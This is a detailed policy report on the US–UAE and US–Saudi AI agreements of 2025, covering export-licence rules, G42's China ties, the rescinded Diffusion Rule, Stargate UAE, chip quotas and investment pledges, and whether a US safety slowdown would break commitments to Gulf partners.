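# US–Gulf AI chip and data-center agreements as foreign-policy commitments

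## Why do Gulf states need US permission to buy AI chips?

Under the US–Gulf AI agreements, a set of understandings mostly from 2025, the United States lets the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of advanced AI chips and supports the building of very large data centers there. In return, the Gulf states offered investment, controls on who may use the chips, and looser ties with China. The US could make this bargain because American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and US law requires sellers to get government permission before shipping them to many countries. The government can also withhold that permission, and if it decided to slow AI development for safety reasons, it might have to go back on what it had offered the Gulf.

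### Chips, data centers and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, as AI models require. A data center is one or more buildings that house thousands of these chips, along with their power supply, cooling and cabling.

Developers use AI chips both to train models and to run them. During training, the chips process a huge amount of text, images or other data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it performs well. Training the largest models takes many thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means applying the finished weights to a user's request. A single request takes little computing, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes a great deal. Most AI chips can do either job, so nobody can tell from the number of chips in a country whether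 they are being used for training or inference.

Companies usually give the size of a data center in megawatts, while export officials count chips. US officials counted their 2025 approvals for the Gulf in Nvidia GB300s, which come in racks of 72 chips. The analyst firm TrendForce estimated in Reuters' *'Stargate UAE' AI data centre to come online in 2026* that one rack draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 1,430 racks, or a little over 100,000 chips.

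| Power | Racks at 140 kW each | GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts | about 1,430 | about 103,000 |
| 1 gigawatt | about 7,140 | about 514,000 |
| 5 gigawatts | about 35,700 | about 2.6 million |

The campus planned in Abu Dhabi is to reach 5 gigawatts. Its first part, Stargate UAE, is to reach 1 gigawatt, and the companies building it said that the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives around 100,000 chips for the whole 1-gigawatt phase, while Reuters gives that number for the first 200 megawatts. The Reuters figure is more plausible because 100,000 GB300 chips would draw only about 200 megawatts, though somewhat fewer would fit if the stated megawatts also have to cover cooling and other equipment.

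### How US law follows a chip abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and many of those chips never enter the United States. The US government still controls their export because it defines the scope of its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) very broadly. These rules determine which goods need permission for which destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

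According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations (EAR) cover every item of US origin, wherever in the world it is, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts (25 percent by value for most destinations). The foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods that contain no American parts. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), a foreign product can fall under the EAR if it, or the plant that made it, derives directly from specified US technology or software. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS applied the rule to any firm using American technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. BIS later wrote a version for advanced AI chips. A chip that goes straight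 from a Taiwanese factory to Abu Dhabi can therefore need American permission.

Whether a sale under the EAR needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners, while the D groups contain countries that raise particular concerns, including national security (D:1) and missile technology (D:4). Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. When an export licence is required, the exporter (for example, Nvidia or Microsoft), not the Gulf buyer, applies to BIS for permission to send specified goods to a specified recipient. This permission usually comes with conditions. The same rules cover re-export to a third country and transfer to another firm in the same country, so the buyer cannot freely pass the chips on.

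### How the chip rules came to cover the Gulf

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, aimed at China and Macau. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also on one of two lists of favored partners, effective November 17, 2023. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the countries that now needed licences included all six Gulf monarchies.

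The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) records that the UAE belonged to two country groups, D:4 and D:3, the second of which is for chemical and biological concerns. It came under the chip controls through D:4, which officials had drawn up with missiles in mind. BIS justified the extension by the risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold to the newly covered countries, or the use of them, would end up with China. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), US officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting computing power from overseas cloud services, which requires no smuggling, or building data centers through shell companies in countries that could still import chips.

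The written terms for the Gulf were mild. BIS said it would generally presume approval for destinations outside D:5, and presume denial only for Macau, D:5 countries and companies headquartered there. But Washington granted some licences for the UAE only after months of negotiation, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and those negotiations centered on one company.

### G42 and its Chinese ties

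G42 is the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, and its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, alleged in the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) that G42 did extensive business with Chinese military companies, state-owned firms and the Chinese intelligence services. He asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. The letter named Huawei and the gene-sequencing group BGI as current partners, according to AFP's *US lawmaker calls for probe of UAE tech firm over China ties* (2024). The Washington Institute traced part of the connection to G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who had made a deal with Huawei for an earlier company, Pegasus, shortly before G42 was founded.

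G42 categorically denied the allegations. In a statement carried in The Malaysian Insight's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024), it said its strategy was to align fully with its American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technology. The committee's claims rest on documents that outsiders cannot easily check. It is better established that G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in various Chinese technology companies.

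In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion minority investment in G42, which came with a board seat and an unusual contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the contract is between the two companies, though both governments took part in the negotiations. As Chavez describes it, the contract commits the companies to follow US export law and maintain safeguards against diversion, sets up a joint compliance committee, and provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a facility Microsoft would operate in the UAE, with limits on access.

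Accounts differ on how freely G42 cut its Chinese ties. The Carnegie Endowment describes the divestment as part of an exchange for access to Nvidia chips. Chavez calls it a voluntary corporate decision and points out that the contract with Microsoft did not require it. These accounts are compatible, because G42 had no contractual duty to cut the ties but probably would not have received the licences if it had kept them.

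Two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, remained unpersuaded. In mid-2024 they asked for an intelligence briefing on the Microsoft partnership and said in a letter on the House Foreign Affairs Committee website that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities. Concerns also extended beyond G42. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story from May 2025, noted that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still present in the UAE and cited a source who had told Reuters of organized chip smuggling to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

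### The Diffusion Rule and its end

The G42 negotiation had taken months, and US officials did not want to repeat it country by country. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It replaced much of the case-by-case bargaining with three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies had essentially unrestricted access to chips, while China, Russia and other adversaries had almost none. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier and faced an import cap, which the Carnegie Endowment put at roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. A country could double its cap by reaching an agreement with the US government.

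A cap of 50,000 chips was very small for the Gulf's plans. Even if all 50,000 had been GB300s, they would have filled just under 100 megawatts, or a tenth of Stargate UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the caps were measured in total processing performance. Newer chips use that up faster, so the real number would have been smaller still.

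Companies could get around the cap. A company such as G42 could apply to become a "validated end user", which would give it its own allocation in return for meeting strict security requirements. American cloud companies could get a blanket authorization if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Either way, large data centers in the Gulf would have operated under limits set by Washington. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the rule as partly a response to growing Saudi and Emirati interest in AI exports.

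Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Their more serious argument was that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* likewise warned that the rule might lead to a rival, China-led set of AI technologies. Biden officials replied that China had no large surplus of AI chips to export, and that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center abroad with its own advanced chips. Much of the dispute was about whether China could supply other countries, and the answer can change as Chinese production grows.

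The Trump administration sided with the critics. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It objected, among other things, that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". BIS promised to formally rescind and replace the rule. In July 2026 the rule's worldwide licence requirement was still in the EAR, as the Federal Register shows, but BIS was enforcing it for fewer countries.

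The announcement therefore removed the cap on the Gulf but kept the licence requirement. BIS kept enforcing it for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so the UAE and Saudi Arabia were again under the terms of the 2023 rule. BIS also kept the controls on Chinese companies operating abroad, which it had to clarify in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS did not lift the licence requirement until July 2026, and then only for AI chips going to listed recipients in the UAE.

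### What each side wanted

By the time President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, both sides had reasons to want something broader than individual licences. The UAE had spent billions of dollars trying to become an AI power and needed a predictable supply of chips. It also wanted good relations with both the United States, its longtime ally, and China, its largest trading partner. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that the UAE could follow American standards on chips and cloud computing while continuing to trade with China in other areas. Saudi Arabia wanted computing power for Vision 2030, its national development plan, and launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, in May 2025.

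According to Chavez, the United States hoped to tie the region's digital infrastructure to US technology before China could, open new markets for chips and cloud services, and attract Gulf money for AI development at home. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said in Riyadh that the earlier controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners". That is doubtful, because BIS had deliberately extended the 2023 rule beyond China and explained why. Still, the remark was a clear enough signal to Gulf governments that the administration saw them as partners. That week, the United States and the UAE announced a government-to-government framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

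### Slowdowns and commitments

A slowdown is a limit that a government sets, for safety, on developing or deploying advanced AI or on the computing power for it. A government might want one if AI systems were gaining abilities faster than anyone could test them or be confident of controlling them. Such systems might help people make weapons, or might act against their operators' intentions, and some of the damage could be irreversible. Slower development would give researchers time to work out safeguards.

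Washington could use export licences to slow AI development, but that would be a new purpose for them. The controls that reached the Gulf in 2023 restricted who gets the chips, and a buyer could satisfy them by proving that it kept China out. A slowdown would limit how much advanced AI anyone builds, so it could cut off a partner that had met every American demand. That partner would have good reason to say that the United States had broken its word.

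Whether it would be right depends on what "commitment" means. A commitment can be a legal duty, such as the contract between Microsoft and G42, which an arbitrator can enforce. It can be a political promise made in public, which no court will enforce, though a government that breaks it loses trust and goodwill. Or it can be an expectation that others have acted on, even if nobody explicitly promised anything. G42 gave up its Chinese holdings and equipment because it expected American chips, and it could not easily get them back if the chips stopped coming. A single US decision could breach no legal duty and still defeat expectations on which Gulf companies had spent billions.

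The questions are whether a US slowdown would break a commitment to the UAE or Saudi Arabia in any of these senses, how breaking it would harm the United States, and whether the prospect of that harm would deter Washington from slowing down.

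## What did the United States and the UAE promise each other?

The two governments announced their framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, while President Trump was in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The published text is four sentences long, about 160 words. The same wording appears in the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* and in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' release of the same title (2025). It specifies no number of chips or sum of money and sets one deadline. Most of what people call the UAE chip deal comes instead from White House and Commerce Department statements, company announcements, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, and people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

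### The published text

The governments first agree to establish the framework to strengthen cooperation on critical technologies and protect those technologies "based on a set of joint commitments". They do not list the commitments. The White House described several that week that are not in the four-sentence published text, so the text is probably a summary of a longer document whose wording outsiders cannot check.

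The United States promised that it "will facilitate deeper technology cooperation with the UAE", including the launch of a 1-gigawatt data center, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. A government can facilitate a project by granting export licences quickly, by encouraging American companies to take part, or just by not objecting. The promise doesn't mention chips or licences, but a 1-gigawatt AI data center holds about half a million GB300s, and in 2025 Nvidia could not ship any of them to Abu Dhabi without a licence. Washington could hardly have claimed to be facilitating the project if it had refused every application, but it could have made that claim while approving them slowly, in small batches and with conditions.

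The United States promised to help launch 1 gigawatt. The 5 gigawatts appear only as a plan, and nothing in the text commits Washington to help with the other four. The promise to help "launch" 1 gigawatt is also weaker than it looks. The Commerce Department announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that the partners were already breaking ground on the 1-gigawatt data center, so an American official could argue that the launch had happened before any chips arrived. Emirati officials would no doubt answer that they had spent months negotiating for a data center with chips in it.

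The same sentence adds that the project will meet "robust US security standards". This works as a condition on the American promise, but the text names no standard and does not say who decides whether the UAE has met it. The sentence ends by mentioning "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure", in the UAE and globally, which is the closest the text comes to AI safety. Washington could perhaps cite that phrase later to defend a slowdown, though the officials who presented the agreement talked about chips leaking to third parties, not about the dangers of the AI systems themselves.

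The governments promise to work together to "make more efficient" the process for UAE funds to invest in the United States. This favors the UAE, since foreign buyers of sensitive American companies often face long national-security reviews. The text mentions an existing Emirati program of investment in American digital infrastructure, but nothing in the four sentences obliges the UAE to spend money.

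Last, the two governments promised to set up a working group within 30 days, by mid-June 2025, to carry out the framework and assess progress. This is the only deadline in the text, which sets none for the data center, the security standards or the investment process.

### What officials added

The commitment usually called matching investment comes from the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). According to the White House, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This is more specific than anything in the published text, because it ties the size of the UAE's obligation to something measurable. But if an Emirati fund buys a tenth of a 1-gigawatt data center in Texas, the wording leaves unclear whether the whole gigawatt counts or only a tenth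 of it. The White House also gives no date, so the UAE could build at home first and match later.

The fact sheet also lists "historic commitments" by the UAE to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology. It does not name the regulations.

According to the Commerce Department, G42 builds the campus and American companies help operate it. The computing power is reserved for US hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that run the largest cloud services) and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments will strengthen "Know-Your-Customer" checks, which require a cloud company to identify its clients before renting them computing power. These checks address the long-standing worry about Chinese institutions renting American computing power abroad.

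Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that Washington would authorize advanced data centers in the UAE or elsewhere abroad only if they worked with operators and cloud providers that the US government had approved, such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and AWS. The National quoted the post in *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). The United States set this condition for its own future approvals, and it let Washington decide which operators were acceptable.

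In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) gave the fullest Emirati account of the security controls. He said approved UAE organizations that acquire controlled American technology will follow physical and cybersecurity rules under a "Regulated Technology Environment", with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. He did not say how often the audits would take place or what would happen to an organization that failed one.

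According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, G42 has since begun piloting a "Common Operating Picture", a system that uses cryptography to track the work done on its American chips and lets US partners verify in real time who is using them. None of the May 2025 statements required this. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed the system and described it as voluntary. If so, G42 could presumably drop it without breaking a promise.

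None of these statements explicitly commits the UAE to distance itself from China. The claim that it made such a commitment comes from journalists. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. The scope of that promise is unclear. Alibaba opened a second data center in Dubai in October 2025, five months after the framework, according to an industry report that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarized in *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). That would be hard to explain if the promise covered the whole country, but easier if it covers only G42 and the sites that hold American chips. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute described roughly this arrangement to The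 National in May 2025, saying that the UAE had reserved its highest-level technology partnerships for American companies but that Chinese companies could still do business there.

### The 500,000 chips

The best-known term of the deal, that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year starting in 2025, appears in no official statement. Reuters reported it as part of a preliminary agreement on May 15, 2025, in a story carried by Malay Mail, citing two unnamed sources. They said the arrangement would last at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would receive a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that might build data centers in the UAE. The sources also said that for every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States, a stricter matching requirement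 than the White House described.

They added that the two sides were still negotiating and the terms could change. One said opposition within the US government had grown over the previous day.

KSL noted that the White House and the Commerce Department did not mention this number or any greater access to chips when the governments announced the agreement. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* likewise reported that American officials did not specify in their statements which chips the campus would use. The closest thing to a general promise of supply came from another unnamed source, who told The National that "approved UAE entities will have access to the chips they need". The word "approved" leaves the decision to whoever grants the approval.

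The figure is plausible as a negotiating number because it matches the campus's planned power capacity of 5 gigawatts. Running 500,000 GB300s, one year's quota, would take just under 1 gigawatt. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, estimated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million B200s, another chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Five years at 500,000 chips a year gives the same total, so negotiators may well have had the whole campus in mind when they discussed the quota. But neither government confirmed the draft quota in any of its statements from that month.

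The sources also said that a later working group would define what counted as an advanced chip. The definition matters because the draft for the UAE reportedly counted chips, while the Diffusion Rule's cap counted processing performance. If "most advanced" meant whatever Nvidia was selling at the time, 500,000 chips in 2030 would provide far more computing power than 500,000 in 2025, and the UAE's allowance would grow without renegotiation.

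Washington approved much less in 2025. In November it authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, as Kamel reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). That is about a third of G42's reported share for one year.

### Who promised what

Companies made their own promises a week after the framework. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* set the earliest target for working computing power, 200 megawatts in 2026. The table lists this target with the governments' commitments and the terms that come only from unnamed sources or press reports.

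| Promise | Who made or reported it | How specific | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US facilitates cooperation, including the launch of a 1 GW data center | Both governments, in the published text | Gives a size, but no chips or licences | None |
| Easier investment in the US by UAE funds | Both governments, in the published text | No measure of "more efficient" | None |
| Working group | Both governments, in the published text | Clear | Within 30 days |
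| UAE matches its data centers with equal ones in the US | White House | Size follows the UAE's own; the form is open | None |
| UAE aligns its security regulations | White House | Names no law | None |
| Customer checks, and computing power reserved for approved providers | US Department of Commerce | Names types of customer | None |
| US approves only sites with approved operators | Lutnick, on X | Names examples | None |
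| Audits and third-party checks | Al Otaiba | Names procedures, not how often | None |
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | OpenAI and its partners | Exact | 2026 |
| $1.4 trillion of UAE investment | UAE, according to the White House | Exact total, broad list of sectors | Ten years |
| 500,000 chips a year, a fifth for G42 | Unnamed sources, on a draft | Exact | 2025 to at least 2027, perhaps 2030 |
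| UAE cuts AI ties with China | Reuters, in The Straits Times | Scope unclear | None |

The promises the United States officially made were the vaguest, while the precise ones came from companies, the UAE or anonymous sources. An American official can therefore truthfully deny that Washington ever publicly promised the UAE half a million chips a year. But Emirati officials had some reason to expect more than the text guarantees, because the UAE was planning a campus that would need millions of chips and Trump had attended its unveiling.

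### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the furthest along of the promised projects. The partners announced it on May 22, 2025, and *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, describes their roles. G42 builds the 1-gigawatt cluster through its company Khazna Data Centers, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and security. SoftBank is also a partner, but the announcement doesn't specify its role.

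The announcement focuses on inference and contains little about training. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the platform would let every UAE government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the world's most advanced models. OpenAI said the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. According to the Commerce Department's release, American cloud companies could use the wider campus in Abu Dhabi to serve the nearly half of the world's people who live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. None of these statements rules out training.

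The partners began with a memorandum of understanding rather than a full contract for 1 gigawatt, according to a Cisco release reproduced in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The same page reports that G42 would pay for the buildings and that, in May 2025, the partners had not finalized anything beyond the first 200 megawatts. The US government therefore promised to facilitate the launch of 1 gigawatt when the companies had settled only a fifth of it.

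Reuters puts the cost of the whole gigawatt at $30 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centers, estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If so, the reported quota is too small for the building schedule. G42's share, 100,000 chips a year, would fill about 200 megawatts annually, so G42 would need five years to fill 1 gigawatt, but in October 2025 it said it expected to finish in three. Either some of the American companies' chips were also meant for Stargate UAE, or G42 expected more chips than the draft allotted it.

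Work on the site moved quickly at first. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to June 2025. By December, more than 5,000 workers were on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete for the first phase, according to Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. He said the 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June 2026 the target had slipped slightly, to before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi this year*. In September, while the UAE was revising plans for the rest of the campus after Iranian attacks, G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

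The first 200 megawatts had not come online by mid-November 2026, as far as the public evidence shows. The industry report that Al Bayan covered on November 16 projected a start in the last quarter of the year. Two days later, Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no capacity running, and projected that the first two buildings would both be operating in December. But Epoch AI's newest satellite image was a year old, which weakens its evidence that nothing was running. Its projection also rests partly on a comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, that was more than a year behind schedule. An opening in December 2026 would only just meet the partners' original target.

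The UAE Embassy gives a different figure, with the "first 500-megawatts" of the campus coming online in 2026. This is hard to believe because, according to Al Bayan, all the data centers operating in the UAE in 2026 had a combined capacity of about 476 megawatts, and those under construction totaled about 417. The ambassador, Al Otaiba, also wrote in 2025 that the plan for 2026 was 200 megawatts. The embassy may be counting planned capacity or other sites.

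At 5 gigawatts, the campus would have more than ten times the combined capacity of all the data centers now operating in the UAE. The industry report describes a plan to add 250 megawatts each quarter after the first phase, which would bring the campus to full size in about five years. At that rate Stargate UAE would reach 1 gigawatt around the end of 2027, close to Epoch AI's estimate of January 2028. But Khazna had only 360 megawatts under construction in the whole country. Even if all of it were for the campus, it would cover little more than four months of growth at the planned pace.

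### The $1.4 trillion

The UAE made its largest financial promise in March 2025, before the chip agreement, when it pledged to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years in U.S. AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy, quantum computing, biotechnology and manufacturing. The White House said in May that the AI agreement "supports" this pledge, so the $1.4 trillion may well include the money for matching data centers. At Reuters' figure of $30 billion a gigawatt, matching the full 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $150 billion, a little over a tenth of the pledge.

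To keep its pledge, the UAE would have to invest an average of $140 billion in the United States each year until 2035. According to the White House's fact sheet, all the direct investment it had built up there over decades totaled $35 billion in 2023, a quarter of that amount.

The announcements that followed are a poor guide to how much the UAE has spent. In May 2025 the White House claimed over $200 billion in new deals, but that total combined investment, purchases and a forecast of economic benefit. Emirates Global Aluminium would build a $4 billion smelter in Oklahoma, and Etihad Airways would spend $14.5 billion on Boeing aircraft. The largest figure, $181 billion, was an estimate of how much a cloud project by Amazon and Emirati partners would add to the UAE's digital economy by 2033, not money going to the United States.

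Some Emirati money has reached American data centers. In July 2026 a group including BlackRock and MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI investment company, completed its purchase of the US data-center company Aligned, as Rahman reported in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (2026). The deal valued Aligned at $40 billion, and the group committed a further $5 billion to the company. This $45 billion is not all Emirati investment, because MGX was one of several investors and the $40 billion is an enterprise value, which includes Aligned's debts. The sellers were the Australian firm Macquarie and its co-investors, so the purchase mainly changed who owned existing data centers. The further $5 billion could add new ones if it is spent.

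The UAE Embassy says its country is investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in the UAE and the United States combined under the partnership, but it does not itemize the sum. The public record suggests that the UAE has invested billions, and that nobody outside the two governments can say how many billions or how much of the pledge remains.

It is easier to judge whether the UAE has kept its matching promise, because it has owed little so far. Under the White House's wording, the UAE must support American data centers as large as those it has at home, and Stargate UAE had nothing running in mid-November 2026. A share of Aligned might well cover the first 200 megawatts. The obligation would grow as each part of the campus opened, but would stop growing if Washington stopped supplying chips. The United States would then lose its claim to further Emirati investment, even though the UAE had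 never refused to honor it.

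## What did the United States and Saudi Arabia promise each other?

Humain, Saudi Arabia's new state-owned AI company, made deals with American chipmakers in May 2025, but Washington and Riyadh did not sign an AI agreement until November. With the UAE, the governments went first, announcing a framework in Abu Dhabi in May, and the companies announced their project a week later. In October, Chavez wrote that Saudi Arabia had no announced counterpart to the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, so oversight of its chips would depend on ordinary US export controls, Saudi rules and the companies' own compliance systems.

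### Humain's first deals

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched the AI company Humain in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Humain said it wanted to process 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030.

Humain's best-known early deal was with Nvidia. According to Nvidia, Humain would build data centers with a projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts and fill them with several hundred thousand chips over five years. The first phase was 18,000 GB300 chips, which would fill 250 racks and draw about 35 megawatts, or 7 percent of the planned capacity.

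Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and Humain announced that they would jointly invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", a group of data centers for training and running AI models. This was in addition to the $5.3 billion that AWS planned to spend on an ordinary cloud region in Saudi Arabia. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, agreed to invest $10 billion in data centers jointly with Humain.

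None of these companies could deliver advanced chips without export licences, and by October 2025 nobody had disclosed a licence for the first 18,000 chips. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute wrote in *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* that the Gulf agreements announced in May had moved more slowly than expected. Explanations for the delay included China's role in the region and resistance within the US bureaucracy.

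### The November 2025 agreement

On November 18, 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had signed an AI memorandum of understanding. The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. These may be two documents or two names for one. Mogielnicki described two signings, while Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia secures access to cutting-edge American AI systems under strategic agreement* (2025) treated them as a single agreement.

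The governments' *Joint Statement* (2025) is the main public source on the partnership. It is longer than the text for the UAE but less specific. In its main sentence, it describes a partnership that "encompasses the supply of advanced semiconductors", along with AI applications, AI infrastructure, national capabilities and investment between the two countries. The governments did not specify a number of chips, the size of any data center or a deadline.

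The Saudi text's reference to semiconductors is still important, because the UAE text doesn't mention chips at all. A Saudi official could cite the reference if American chips stopped arriving. But the verb "encompasses" is weaker than the UAE text's "will facilitate," which at least assigns the United States a task. "Encompasses" only describes what the partnership covers, and an American official could say that covering chip supply doesn't guarantee any particular shipment.

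Other official descriptions are stronger. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit says the memorandum gives Saudi Arabia access to "world-leading American systems", which could cover chips, AI models or cloud services. The Saudi communications ministry was more direct. It said the aim was to "enable and provide" advanced chips and to build data centers across the kingdom, according to *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership* (Gad, 2025). Saudi readers therefore received a firmer promise of chips than the two governments made in their joint statement.

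On November 19, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for Humain and G42. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* added that the department would "continue to support" exports of American AI technology to both countries. This is the closest Washington came to promising Saudi Arabia further approvals, though the same sentence extends the support to "other allies and partners around the globe".

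The governments may have agreed to more than they made public. Mogielnicki asked whether they had privately settled on a longer schedule of chip exports, or whether the United States had kept the first allotment small to preserve its leverage. The UAE's quota is reportedly 500,000 chips a year, but press accounts of the visit give no comparable figure for Saudi Arabia.

### What the kingdom offered

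Saudi Arabia's clearest promise was to invest in the United States. It pledged $600 billion during Trump's visit in May, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on that trip. In November the crown prince raised the figure to almost $1 trillion, for American infrastructure, technology and industry. The White House did not say how much would go to AI, and it gave no deadline, whereas the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge has a ten-year term.

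Nothing in the public Saudi terms also reduces the trillion-dollar pledge if the chips don't come, whereas the UAE's matching investment would stop growing if Washington stopped supplying chips. Saudi Arabia could still invest less in response, but it would have to do so openly as retaliation, or quietly by letting projects lapse.

The joint statement describes Saudi Arabia's land, energy and location as advantages for building "AI technology clusters" to serve domestic and foreign customers. The statement gives reasons American companies might build there, but it doesn't oblige the Saudi government to provide a site or power.

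The AI memorandum's security commitments are even vaguer. The White House wrote of protecting American technology from foreign influence but did not name China or describe any safeguard. It also listed the memorandum alongside agreements on nuclear energy, critical minerals and defence, so the two governments may well have seen chips as part of a larger exchange.

### What the companies announced

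Companies announced the largest numbers during the same visit. Humain (2025) announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. At GB300 power levels, these would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. That averages up to 200,000 chips a year, twice G42's reported share of the draft UAE quota.

Humain's figure of 600,000 chips is an upper limit, and it covers data centers in the United States as well as Saudi Arabia. News reports, such as a story carried by the American radio station KFGO, shortened this to a plan to buy 600,000 chips. Humain did not say how it would divide the chips between the two countries. Chips installed in America need no export licence, so Humain could carry out part of the plan even if Washington refused every further Saudi licence. The KFGO story put the value of 35,000 GB300s at about $1 billion. At that price, all 600,000 chips would cost roughly $17 billion.

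Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also announced a network of Saudi data centers, including one of more than 500 megawatts. According to Humain, xAI would help launch the first cluster there, using "approximately 18,000" GB300s that Humain had announced earlier in the year. These appear to be the same chips as in the first phase Nvidia announced in May, so adding the two announcements would count them twice. The 500 megawatts may also overlap, since Nvidia gave that figure in May for Humain's own data centers.

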